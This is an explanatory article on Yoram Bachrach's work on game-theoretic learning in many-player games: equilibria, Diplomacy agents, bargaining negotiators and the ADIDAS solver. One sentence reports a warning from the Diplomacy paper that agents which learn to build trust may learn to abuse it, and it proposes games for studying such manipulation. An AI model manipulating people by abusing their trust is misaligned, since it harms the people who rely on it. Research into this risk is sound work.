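# Yoram Bachrach on scaling game-theoretic learning in many-player games

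## Why games with many players are hard, and why DeepMind studied them

Yoram Bachrach is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Bachrach was in the machine learning group at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from 2009 to 2017 and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2018 to 2024, and then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, in London. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out machine learning research, still lists Bachrach at FAIR. Many of the pre-DeepMind papers on Bachrach's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, deal with voting power, auctions and how coalitions share what they win. At DeepMind, Bachrach and colleagues combined game theory with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by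 trial and error, and wrote a series of papers on games too large for classical methods. The papers are joint work, one with 27 authors, and few texts give Bachrach's view alone.

### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two drivers leave the same suburb each morning. Each picks the bridge or the tunnel without knowing the other's choice. The bridge is faster, but either road clogs if both drivers take it. Each cell lists driver 1's payoff first, then driver 2's.

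| | Driver 2: bridge | Driver 2: tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: bridge** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Driver 1: tunnel** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a normal-form game, in which all players pick one action each at the same time and a table gives everyone's payoff for each combination of actions. A driver may also choose at random, using a probability distribution over actions called a mixed strategy. A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most against the other players' strategies. For example, the best response to a driver who always takes the bridge is to take the tunnel.

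A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The drivers' game has three equilibria. In the first, driver 1 takes the bridge and driver 2 takes the tunnel. In the second, they swap routes. In the third, both randomise, taking the bridge with probability 2/3 and the tunnel with probability 1/3. Each driver then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from the bridge and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from the tunnel, so neither has a reason to change.

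Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from being safe in this sense. If both drivers toss a fair coin, each averages 0.75. A driver who switched to the bridge every day would average 1, a gain of 0.25. Papers differ in the exact measure. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained for a seven-player board game and defines exploitability as the margin by which a best-responding adversary would defeat a population of players who all use the same policy.

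Suppose each driver picks one of several self-driving programs instead of a road, and receives whatever payoff the program earns. The drivers are then playing a meta-game, in which each action is the choice of a trained agent to play on one's behalf. Anthony and colleagues call this electing an "AI champion". A meta-game reduces an enormous game like Diplomacy to a table with as many actions as there are trained agents. But the number of players stays the same, and someone has to run the agents against each other to fill in the table.

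### The size of the table

With two drivers, the table has four outcomes and eight payoffs, and adding a third driver increases these to eight outcomes and 24 payoffs. A game with *n* players and *m* actions per player has *mⁿ* outcomes and *n* × *mⁿ* payoffs. Researchers call the whole table the payoff tensor.

Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) studied games with seven players and 21 actions each in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. A two-player game with 21 actions each has 882 payoffs, one for each player in each outcome. With seven players, there are 21⁷ = 1,801,088,541 outcomes, about 1.8 billion, and seven times as many payoffs, about 12.6 billion. (The abstract's figure of "several billion outcomes" fits the number of payoffs better.) Storing the payoffs would take about 50 gigabytes at four bytes each. Measuring them would be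 a bigger problem, since a single machine playing one game per outcome, at one game per second, would need 57 years.

Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft, required finding the equilibrium of a two-player meta-game with 888 actions, which a modern solver does in seconds. A seven-player meta-game with 888 actions has roughly 4 × 10²⁰ outcomes, and the same authors estimate that solving it naively would take longer than the age of the universe.

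Size is only part of the trouble, because the equations change character as well. Player *i*'s expected payoff under mixed strategies *x* is

*uᵢ(x)* = Σₐ *uᵢ(a)* Πⱼ *xⱼ(aⱼ)*,

the payoff of each combination of actions *a*, weighted by the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their parts of it. If driver 2 takes the bridge with probability *q*, the bridge is worth 2(1 − *q*) to driver 1, a straight line in *q*. Add a driver who takes it with probability *r* and the value becomes 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), in which the unknowns multiply each other. Two-player games therefore lead to what mathematicians call a linear complementarity problem and larger ones to a nonlinear one. Gemp and colleagues quote a textbook's verdict on the nonlinear kind: "often hopelessly impractical to solve exactly".

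### What two-player zero-sum games offer

Most of the famous successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Anthony and colleagues say researchers have preferred these games because algorithms can solve them in polynomial time, and because the solutions carry worst-case guarantees and are interchangeable. The game between the two drivers, whose interests partly coincide, already lacks the guarantees and the interchangeability.

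In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not hold for the two drivers. A driver in the randomised equilibrium expects 2/3, but that falls to 1/3 if the other driver takes the bridge every day. Taking the bridge one day in three does guarantee an expected 2/3, but that strategy is not part of any of the three equilibria.

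Interchangeability means that two players can compute different equilibria, each play their own part of the one they computed, and still end up in an equilibrium. Without it, players can compute correctly and still fail to coordinate. If driver 1 settles on the equilibrium that gives driver 1 the bridge, and driver 2 on the one that gives driver 2 the bridge, both take the bridge and both get nothing. A game can have many equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over another, which economists call the equilibrium selection problem. Symmetry would favour the randomised equilibrium, the only one that treats the drivers alike, but it gives them a combined 4/3 on average, while either of the others gives them 3. Gemp and colleagues partly get round the problem by following a path that leads, in almost all games, to one particular equilibrium. This determines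 which equilibrium a program reports, but it cannot make other players, who may never have heard of the path, play their part in that equilibrium.

Equilibria are also harder to compute in games with more players. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but his proof doesn't give an efficient way to find one. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), exact computation is PPAD-complete for two players with arbitrary payoffs, which puts it among the hardest members of a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. For three players it is FIXP-complete. FIXP is a class of exact fixed-point problems whose answers can be irrational numbers.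 Requiring payoffs to be zero-sum doesn't help once there are more than two players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who does nothing and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' total.

A solver may settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some ε by deviating. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, every set of strategies satisfies ε = 1, so a useful guarantee has to be well below that. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best guarantees of polynomial-time algorithms, which are about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. It also cites a rule that converts a guarantee of α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more player. Applying this rule four times to the three-player figure gives a guarantee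 of only 0.83 for seven players.

Deng and colleagues also prove that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm reaches ε in every game. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that a standard PPAD problem takes close to exponential time. Preprints from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of the older exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, but Deng and colleagues note that PPAD-ETH already allows for savings in running time of the size reported.

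These theorems concern the hardest possible payoff tables, and the games people care about may be much easier to solve. DeepMind's work on large games depends on that being true. Gemp and colleagues state that their sampling method is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, and they support it with experiments.

### The team's own map of the field

DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team, to which Bachrach belonged, summarized its research in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022). The 14-page paper has 27 authors and appeared in *AI Communications*, in a special issue on multi-agent research in the United Kingdom. Because the team is describing its own work and reports no new experiments, its account of what remains unsolved carries more weight than its praise for particular methods.

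The survey sorts multi-agent research along seven axes. Six describe the game: the number of players (two, more than two, many or infinitely many), whether the players are all AI agents or include humans, whether their incentives are competitive, cooperative or mixed, whether the game's states are discrete or continuous, whether play is one-shot, repeated or sequential, and how much the players can observe. The seventh is the field that inspires the research, such as game theory, evolution or sociology. Diplomacy, for example, has several players, mixed motives and a long sequence of moves, while a meta-game between Diplomacy agents has the same number of players but only a single move.

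Gemp and colleagues regard the Nash equilibrium as widely accepted for two-player zero-sum games. For other games, they write, "it is less clear what optimal play entails", and the team worked on several candidates at once. One was the Nash equilibrium, which their sampling solver ADIDAS approximates. Another was the correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. For example, a traffic light could send one driver to the bridge and the other to the tunnel, with each equally likely to get either route. This gives each driver an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the randomised Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibria form a convex set, so a rule that favours evenly spread probabilities can single out one of them, and standard quadratic programming software can find it. This solves the problem of choosing among equilibria,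 as long as the players accept the signal. But a correlated equilibrium is in general a distribution over all joint actions, and seven players with 21 actions each have 1.8 billion joint actions. The team's remaining candidate, drawn from evolutionary dynamics, was a set of scores that reflect where a population ends up in the long run as players keep switching to strategies with higher payoffs. These scores are also unique, and they take little computation.

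For games with very large numbers of players, the survey covers mean-field games. If the players are interchangeable and anonymous, each one needs to know only how the crowd as a whole behaves, and theorists can let the number of players go to infinity. Under structural conditions on the game, the equilibrium of this infinite game approximates that of the finite one, with an error that shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. The team adapted fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best responds to the average of the others' past play, to such games and applied its algorithms to flocking and vehicle routing. Most of these algorithms need further conditions to converge, but according to the survey, one of them, Mean-Field PSRO, works in all games. A seven-player board game has too many players for a payoff table to be practical and too few for the mean-field approximation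 to be accurate.

Games can also be large because each player has many strategies. An agent that runs on a neural network has infinitely many, one for each possible setting of the network. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) handle this by building a meta-game step by step. Each round computes an equilibrium among the agents trained so far, trains a new agent as an approximate best response to it, and adds that agent to the meta-game. Gemp and colleagues report that such methods perform well "despite their lack of guarantees". With more than two players, each round also needs a solver for a many-player normal-form game, and Gemp and colleagues proposed ADIDAS for this in their 2021 paper.

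The survey's authors concede that solution concepts such as equilibria do not yet give a fully satisfactory answer in games with many players and arbitrary payoffs, and that some are intractable to compute. They therefore train agents in skills that seem to help in such games whichever theory is right, including negotiation, forming teams, coordinating with strangers and adapting to social norms. In one study they describe, agents that learned independently failed to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition, but learned to form and enforce them once the researchers added a mechanism for contracts between peers. In another, on negotiating teams, agents learned to share gains much as power indices from cooperative game theory would prescribe. According to dblp, Bachrach is the first author of a 2020 paper on that subject.

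The agenda also includes evaluation, for a related reason. Bobsleigh teams can be ranked by time alone because their times hardly depend on who else races, but a football team's results depend on its opponents. DeepMind's team looked to meta-games for ratings that take this dependence into account.

### The reasons the researchers gave

Anthony and colleagues argue that most real-world problems of interest are not purely adversarial, citing planning routes around congestion, negotiating contracts and dealing with clients. Self-interested parties can gain by cooperating in all of these, and a program that treats everyone else as an enemy will miss those gains. A note on contributions names Anthony, Marc Lanctot and Bachrach as the paper's writers, so this argument is closer to Bachrach's own words than most. Anthony and colleagues chose Diplomacy because its designer built it to put cooperation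 and competition in tension. They acknowledge that the game is very abstract, about as far from real conflict as chess, and that business or logistics would be hard to simulate well enough for their methods to apply.

Cooperation is also the motive in the survey. Gemp and colleagues write of "problems of cooperation between AI agents and their peers", where the peers may be humans or other agents, and they hope for benefits ranging from smoother traffic to pandemic preparedness and global trade. The Diplomacy paper warns that agents that learn to establish trust may also learn to abuse it, and proposes games as a sandbox for studying manipulation before it appears in real applications. In both papers, these are hopes for later research. The 2020 experiments measured win rates, steady improvement and exploitability, but did not measure cooperation directly.

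DeepMind also had a narrower, practical reason to study these games: part of the demand for new methods came from the team's own earlier work. Gemp and colleagues point out that researchers who train or rank Diplomacy agents keep running into many-player equilibrium problems that existing solvers cannot handle.

After moving to Meta, Bachrach returned to the subject in an invited talk at the 18th International Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory. The abstract, on the University of Bath's *Invited Speaker* page, compares classical algorithms, which search through possible moves and replies, with machine learning, which has produced superhuman play in many settings. Bachrach says the talk will examine the trade-offs between task performance, exploitability, and explainability and transparency, and show that game theory and machine learning together "can offer a good foundation for cooperative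 AI systems". The Diplomacy paper measured performance and exploitability but not transparency, and the abstract does not quantify what an agent would have to give up to be transparent.

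## Training agents for seven-player Diplomacy with sampled best responses

Diplomacy is a board game from 1959 in which seven players fight for control of Europe. All units are equally strong, so a unit can force its way into a contested province only with the support of a neighbouring unit. If France orders its unit in Paris to Burgundy and Germany sends one there from Munich, neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseilles supports the move, France wins by two to one, unless Italy attacks Marseilles and cuts the support. Players may also support each other's units, and winning without such help is nearly impossible. The first player to own 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins.

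All seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. In the No-Press variant they may not exchange messages, so orders are the only way to signal intentions. Anthony and colleagues estimated from records of human games that the seven players together have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of legal orders on a turn, whereas a chess player chooses among fewer than 100 moves.

The strongest agent at the start of 2020 was DipNet. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on more than 150,000 human games to predict players' orders, and it beat the older rule-based programs. They then trained the network further through self-play with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes orders more likely if they led to better results than expected, but this did not significantly improve the agent's rating. When Anthony and colleagues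 tried A2C on their own improved network, its win rate against the imitation agent rose for about three million training steps and then declined.

### Choosing orders by sampling

The DeepMind team wanted to improve an agent by repeatedly computing best responses to its play, but an exact best response in Diplomacy is far out of reach. Their substitute is Sampled Best Response (SBR). It uses two policies, each of which gives probabilities for the orders a player might write in any position, and a value network, which estimates each player's eventual score from a position. To choose orders for player *i*, the program takes four steps:

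1. It draws *B* sets of orders for the six opponents from the base policy, which is the play it wants to respond to.
2. It draws *C* candidate sets of orders for player *i* from the candidate policy.
3. It combines each candidate with each of the *B* draws, works out the next position from the rules, and reads off the value network's estimate for player *i*.
4. It averages each candidate's *B* estimates and plays the candidate with the highest average.

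In symbols, candidate *c* in position *s* gets the score

*Q(c)* = (1/*B*) Σₖ *Vᵢ*(*T*(*s*, *c*, *bₖ*)),

where *bₖ* is the *k*th draw of the opponents' orders, *T* gives the next position, and *Vᵢ* is the value network's estimate. Here is an illustrative case with three candidates and two draws:

| Candidate | Against draw 1 | Against draw 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
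| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.40** |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The program plays B. All candidates need to face the same draws for the comparison to be fair. If the program had tested A only against draw 2 and C only against draw 1, A would have scored 0.4 and C 0.1, although C is better on average.

SBR makes three approximations. It looks for a better move on the current turn only, assuming that everyone follows the usual policy afterwards. It considers only the sampled candidates, so it cannot find a good move that the candidate policy never proposes. It also uses a few samples of the opponents' moves instead of considering all the possibilities. Errors in the value network add further inaccuracy. In training, the team used two samples of opponents' moves and 16 candidates, so each decision took only 32 evaluations.

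Sampling also helped because an exact best response is usually one fixed choice, and a predictable player is easy to beat when everyone moves at once. Marc Lanctot and Julien Pérolat, who co-wrote the paper, studied this in Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among several fields and the highest bidder wins each one. With three fields, a fixed split (*x*, *y*, *z*) loses to (*x* + 1, *y* + 1, *z* − 2). A learner that kept switching to the exact best response therefore made no progress, while one that used SBR moved much closer to equilibrium because different samples led it to different choices.

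In two-player Blotto with ten coins and six fields, fictitious play with SBR took one second to reach an accuracy that took exact fictitious play over three hours. Its accuracy then levelled off because of sampling error, and in games small enough for the exact method to finish, that method eventually became more accurate.

### Three ways to iterate

Bachrach was one of six authors who designed and implemented the training algorithm, best response policy iteration. It starts from networks that imitate human play. In each iteration, all seven players use SBR to choose their orders in a batch of self-play games. The policy network then learns to predict those orders, and the value network learns to predict the results. Versions of the algorithm differ mainly in what SBR responds to.

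Iterated best response (IBR) responds only to the latest policy. With exact best responses, this can cycle, as each policy beats the one before and loses to the next. The other two versions imitate fictitious play by responding to an average of past play.

FPPI-1 (fictitious play policy iteration) stores that average in a single network. Before each training game, the program picks a past iteration at random and recreates its best response, so the network learns a blend of all best responses so far. This forces the network to keep imitating old, weak play. The network also loses information about how opponents act together, because it predicts each player's orders separately.

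The drivers from the previous section show why this matters. Suppose two drivers took different roads every day, and each took the bridge half the time. Separate averages for each driver would keep those frequencies but lose the fact that the drivers never took the same road. Independent draws from those averages would put both drivers on the bridge one day in four, so a third driver who relied on them would plan for traffic that never occurs. The problem is worse in Diplomacy, because a support order is useless unless it matches another unit's move exactly.

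FPPI-2 trains the network on only the latest best response and keeps the old networks. To draw opponents' orders, it picks one old network at random and takes all six opponents' orders from it, which preserves the correlations between them. The candidates and the value estimates can come from the newest and strongest networks. The drawback is that the average policy now exists only as a collection of networks.

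### What fictitious play converges to

In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium. For games with more players, Anthony and colleagues prove a weaker result: continuous-time fictitious play, in which players adjust at every instant, converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution μ over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action instead:

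E[*uᵢ*(*aᵢ′*, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[*uᵢ*(*a*)] for every player *i* and every action *aᵢ′*,

where *a* is drawn from μ and *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' part of it.

The proof tracks each player's regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned so far and what the player earned. At every moment, a player in fictitious play uses the action with the highest total so far. The highest total therefore grows at the same rate as the player's earnings, so regret stops growing after an initial period. Regret divided by elapsed time then shrinks to zero, which is the condition above.

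This doesn't guarantee that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers alternate between their two good arrangements, so that each averages 1.5. A driver who always took the bridge would average 1, and one who always took the tunnel would average 0.5, so the alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if each driver chooses independently, using only the frequencies of their own past choices, both pick a route at random with equal odds, and either could then gain by always taking the bridge. To keep the good outcome, the drivers need a shared signal about which arrangement to use, and Diplomacy players have no such signal.

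The theorem also does not guarantee how well the program plays. It assumes exact best responses in continuous time, and the step-by-step version of fictitious play can fail to keep regret low in the worst case. Adding a bonus for randomness fixes this but introduces an error proportional to the size of the bonus. The FPPI-2 agent in the matches below was the final network, which imitates the latest best response, whereas the theorem concerns the average.

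### How the agents did

In the main test, one agent of one kind played against six of another. A win scored 1, and if a game reached the time limit, the survivors shared the point equally. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%. The table gives the single agent's average score, accurate to within half a percentage point. For each of the three new methods, the score is an average over five training runs.

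| One agent (row) against six (column) | DipNet, imitation | DipNet, A2C | FPPI-1 | IBR | FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, imitation | 14.2% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 28.0% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 30.5% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three methods clearly beat DipNet, and a lone DipNet among six of the new agents almost never won. Anthony and colleagues call FPPI-2 their strongest method and write that it had the best score against every algorithm. That is true against A2C and the three new methods, but FPPI-1 did better against six copies of DipNet. IBR came surprisingly close to FPPI-2, which suggests that much of the gain came from SBR and less from averaging over past policies.

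A comparison of 15 variants shows how much the agents still relied on human play. Variants that drew all their candidates from the latest network scored between 13.2% and 14.3% against six DipNets, no better than another DipNet would. Variants that drew half from the latest network and half from the original human-imitating network scored between 19.4% and 23.9%. Against a mixed population of the new agents, however, the two groups were nearly level, averaging 14.4% and 15.5% respectively. Relying on the latest network alone seems to have produced agents that played well against other new agents but had no advantage against players that imitate humans.

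The paper's closest thing to a measure of cooperation is how often agents supported other players' units. The new agents supported others' attacks more often and others' defence less often, and they spent less time at peace with their neighbours.

The team measured exploitability by playing one SBR player against six copies of an agent. Since SBR only approximates a best response, the result is a lower bound. In the few-shot version, the exploiter had only one, two or four samples of its opponents' orders, and its candidate moves and value network did not come from the agent it was exploiting. This was meant to mimic people, who had learned to beat earlier Diplomacy programs within a few games. With four samples, the exploiter's winning margin was 0.129 against IBR, 0.140 against FPPI-2 and 0.262 against FPPI-1. Few-shot exploitability fell during training, but the strongest exploiters, which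 also used the agent's own value network, reportedly won up to 48% of games, and that figure hardly changed. The authors conclude that their agents "remain fairly exploitable". They also warn that a low few-shot figure need not mean good play, since agents could achieve one by following a fixed script and uniting against anyone who departs from it.

### A rival that searches during play

Four months later, a team at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory Bachrach went on to join, published an agent that reached human level. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, also began by imitating human games, but did no reinforcement learning. On each turn, their agent, SearchBot, lists the most likely orders for every player, usually five for each unit the player has, and looks for an equilibrium of the one-turn game in which everyone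 chooses from these lists. It values an outcome by simulating two or three more rounds of movement with the imitation policy and then applying a value network. The search took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn.

SearchBot finds its equilibrium by regret matching. Each action's regret is how much more it would have earned so far than the player's actual choices, and the player picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In many-player games, regret matching, like fictitious play, guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In practice, however, Gray and colleagues found that the players' separate average strategies came close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn game, and that strategies from independent runs were compatible with each other.

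In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6%, give or take 3.2 points, against a human average of 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Two top finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games against six copies of each bot to look for weaknesses. They scored 39.1% against DipNet and 5.7% against SearchBot. An agent trained to exploit opponents scored at least 42% against a faster imitation of SearchBot, which the researchers believe is easier to exploit than SearchBot itself.

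SearchBot's score of 51.1% against six DipNets isn't comparable with FPPI-2's 19.4%. Gray's team split the points from drawn games in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres, which rewards a large lead even when nobody wins. Their tables include no matches against a DeepMind agent.

One of their experiments does bear on DeepMind's method. It tested BRBot, which uses the same lists as SearchBot but picks the best response to the imitation policy, much as SBR does. BRBot scored 67.3% against six DipNets, more than SearchBot did. But it scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%. A best response works well against opponents who behave as predicted, but less well than equilibrium search against those who don't. BRBot also did far better than SBR, which scored 12.5% against six DipNets when it was applied to DeepMind's human-imitating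 network without further training. Anthony and colleagues blamed their value network, which had learned only from human games. BRBot plays a few turns ahead, which may have protected it from the same weakness.

The follow-up paper *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why human data mattered so much to both teams. Its agent, DORA, was trained by self-play without any human games. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, but one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, which is below an equal share. A DORA also did badly among DORAs from a separate training run, scoring 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the reverse. Each run had apparently settled into its own conventions.

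Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained an agent that started from human-imitating networks and kept proposing human-like orders throughout training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 0.5% against six copies of it. Given these results, DeepMind's decision to keep drawing half its candidates from the imitation network looks sound. The later *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) went further in the same direction, as its title indicates.

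### Negotiators that model their opponents

Bachrach's later papers on learning strategies use policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which add a new best response to a meta-game in each round. FPPI-2 gives every past network equal weight, while PSRO uses a solver to compute the weights from the payoff table.

Li, Lanctot and colleagues, including Bachrach, strengthened the best-response step of PSRO in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The paper appeared at IJCAI in 2025 as *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling*. SBR looks one turn ahead in a game where everyone sees the whole board, whereas their method, Generative Best Response, searches many moves ahead in games with hidden information. Before each simulated line of play, a neural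 network generates a guess at the hidden facts, such as the other side's preferences. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of its stored opponents it is probably facing. For example, if the opponent is equally likely to be a tough negotiator, who refuses a certain offer with probability 0.8, or a generous one, who refuses it with probability 0.2, a refusal raises the probability of the tough one to 0.8.

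The researchers also tried new solvers for the payoff table, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. A Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. A deal worth 7 to each side (7 × 7 = 49) therefore beats one worth 9 and 4 (9 × 4 = 36). The researchers compared solvers in Colored Trails, a three-player trading game, by how little potential gain the players left unused. Bargaining solvers took five of the top six places.

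The main test was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven items without knowing how the other values them. All the items together are worth 10 points to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Search gave a clear advantage against an opponent trained by self-play, and ordinary reinforcement learning without search had not caught up after 20,000 games. People then played for real money against five agents, four of them produced by PSRO. Pairs of humans averaged 6.93 points per player. When humans played the agent chosen for fairness, the average over both sides was 6.69, within the margin of error of the human result, but the humans got 7.39 and the agent 5.98. The agent trained without search or PSRO earned the most for itself of the five agents, 6.50, while its human partners got 5.86.

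None of the agents that played with humans used a bargaining solver for its payoff table. The fair agent's weights came from a correlated equilibrium, and it used bargaining theory only in its search, which maximised the product of the two sides' payoffs. The human study therefore supports using bargaining theory in search, but it did not test the solvers with people. It also involved only two players at a time, so it gives no evidence about negotiations among seven.

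### Strategies written as code

At Meta, Bachrach replaced the neural network with a readable program. Language models that simply pick moves can play poorly and be easy to exploit, as Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, including Bachrach, showed in *Game of Thoughts* (2025). *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, a demonstration paper by Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues at the 2025 IJCAI conference, instead has the language model write a program that plays the game. The paper calls this method LLM-PSRO and applies it to Checkers.

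The process starts with a few Python programs that play Checkers. Each round, every pair plays 1,000 games to fill in a payoff table, and fictitious play finds the Nash equilibrium, which it can do reliably because Checkers is a two-player zero-sum game. The researchers combine the programs into a "Mixture Bot", which picks one program before each game according to the equilibrium probabilities. They show the Mixture Bot's full code to the language model and ask several times for a program that would beat it. Each new program plays 1,000 games against the Mixture Bot, and the best one joins the population. Like SBR, this selection step samples candidates, scores them against the same opposition, and keeps the best one.

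The team did 20 runs of five rounds each, starting every run with three programs. By the end, the three original programs had a combined equilibrium weight of about 1/4, below their 3/8 share of the final population of eight, so the newer programs were stronger on the whole. The evidence is modest because the programs never played against a human or an established Checkers engine, and some of the improvement could come from keeping the best of several attempts, whether or not the model learned anything from its opponents' code. The language model, CodeLlama with seven billion parameters, is far weaker than the coding models of 2026.

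The prompt also grows with every round because it contains the code of every earlier program. Several of Bachrach's former DeepMind co-authors have since worked on this problem. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) give the language model a plain-language summary of the opposing strategies instead of their full code. They also improve each new program through repeated testing before adding it to the population.

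## Approximating a Nash equilibrium from samples of play

ADIDAS, the many-player solver that Gemp and colleagues proposed for use in PSRO, looks up only a small part of the payoff table at a time. The name stands for average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling. Bachrach was one of the paper's nine authors, and it appeared at AAMAS 2022. The method combines two older ideas. One is to define a distance from equilibrium and reduce it by gradient descent. The other is to approach the equilibrium along a path that starts from completely random play.

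### The quantity that ADIDAS reduces

The average deviation incentive (ADI) is what the players would gain if each of them, alone, switched to a best response:

ADI(*x*) = Σₖ [*uₖ*(BRₖ, *x*₋ₖ) − *uₖ*(*xₖ*, *x*₋ₖ)],

where BRₖ is player *k*'s best response to the other players' strategies *x*₋ₖ. The paper leaves out the division by the number of players, so despite its name this ADI is a sum. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For the two coin-tossing drivers, who could each gain 0.25, the ADI is 0.5.

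Gradient descent repeatedly changes each player's probabilities in the direction that lowers the ADI fastest. Without any bonus for randomness, the gradient for player *i* is

−*gᵢ* + Σⱼ *Hᵢⱼ*(BRⱼ − *xⱼ*), summed over the other players *j*.

Here *gᵢ* lists player *i*'s expected payoff from each action, and *Hᵢⱼ* is a table of player *j*'s expected payoffs for every combination of *i*'s and *j*'s actions. Descent moves against the gradient, so the first term pushes player *i* towards actions with high expected payoffs for player *i*. The second term pushes player *i* away from actions that would let the other players gain more by deviating.

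When both drivers toss a coin, the bridge is worth 1 to driver 1 and the tunnel 0.5, so the first term is (−1, −0.5). The correction is (−0.5, 1), because driver 2 has less to gain from switching to the bridge if driver 1 uses it more. The two terms add up to (−1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the mean, which keeps the sum of the probabilities at one, gives (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, driver 1's probability of taking the bridge rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Driver 2 makes the same change, and the ADI falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

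### A path from random play

Descent alone may stop at a point where every small change raises the ADI although the players are not in equilibrium. It also gives no control over which equilibrium it finds. ADIDAS therefore adds a bonus for randomness to each player's payoff:

*uₖ*(*x*) − τ Σₐ *xₖ*(*a*) ln *xₖ*(*a*).

The weight τ is the temperature. With the bonus, a player's best response is no longer a single action but a softmax, which gives every action some probability and better actions more:

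BRₖ(*a*) = exp(*gₖ*(*a*)/τ) / Σ_b exp(*gₖ*(*b*)/τ).

Against a driver who chooses by coin toss, this softened best response takes the bridge with probability 0.51 at temperature 10, 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1.

An equilibrium of the game with the bonus is called a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). At infinite temperature only the bonus matters, and everyone plays uniformly at random. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that a path of QREs leads from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium at temperature zero, called the limiting logit equilibrium. They also proved that this path is unique in almost all games. If we require the two drivers to use the same strategy, each takes the bridge with probability 0.57 in the QRE at temperature 1 and 0.65 at temperature 0.1, and the path ends at the randomised equilibrium, where the probability is 2/3.

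Without that requirement, the drivers' game is one of the exceptions. At a temperature of about 0.73, two more branches split off, leading to the two equilibria in which the drivers take different roads. A small difference between the drivers' payoffs would break the tie. In symmetric games, Gemp and colleagues search only for symmetric equilibria.

ADIDAS follows the path in five steps:

1. It gives all actions equal probability and sets a high temperature.
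2. It draws one action for each player from the current strategies.
3. For each pair of players, it holds everyone else to the drawn actions and looks up the pair's payoffs for all combinations of their own actions.
4. It uses these payoffs to update its estimates and takes a small step down the ADI gradient.
5. If the estimated ADI, with the bonus included, is below a threshold, it halves the temperature. Then it returns to step 2.

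The published code differs a little from this outline. It lowers the temperature from 100 directly to 1 in the first cut, waits a minimum number of steps between cuts, and sets any temperature below 0.001 to zero.

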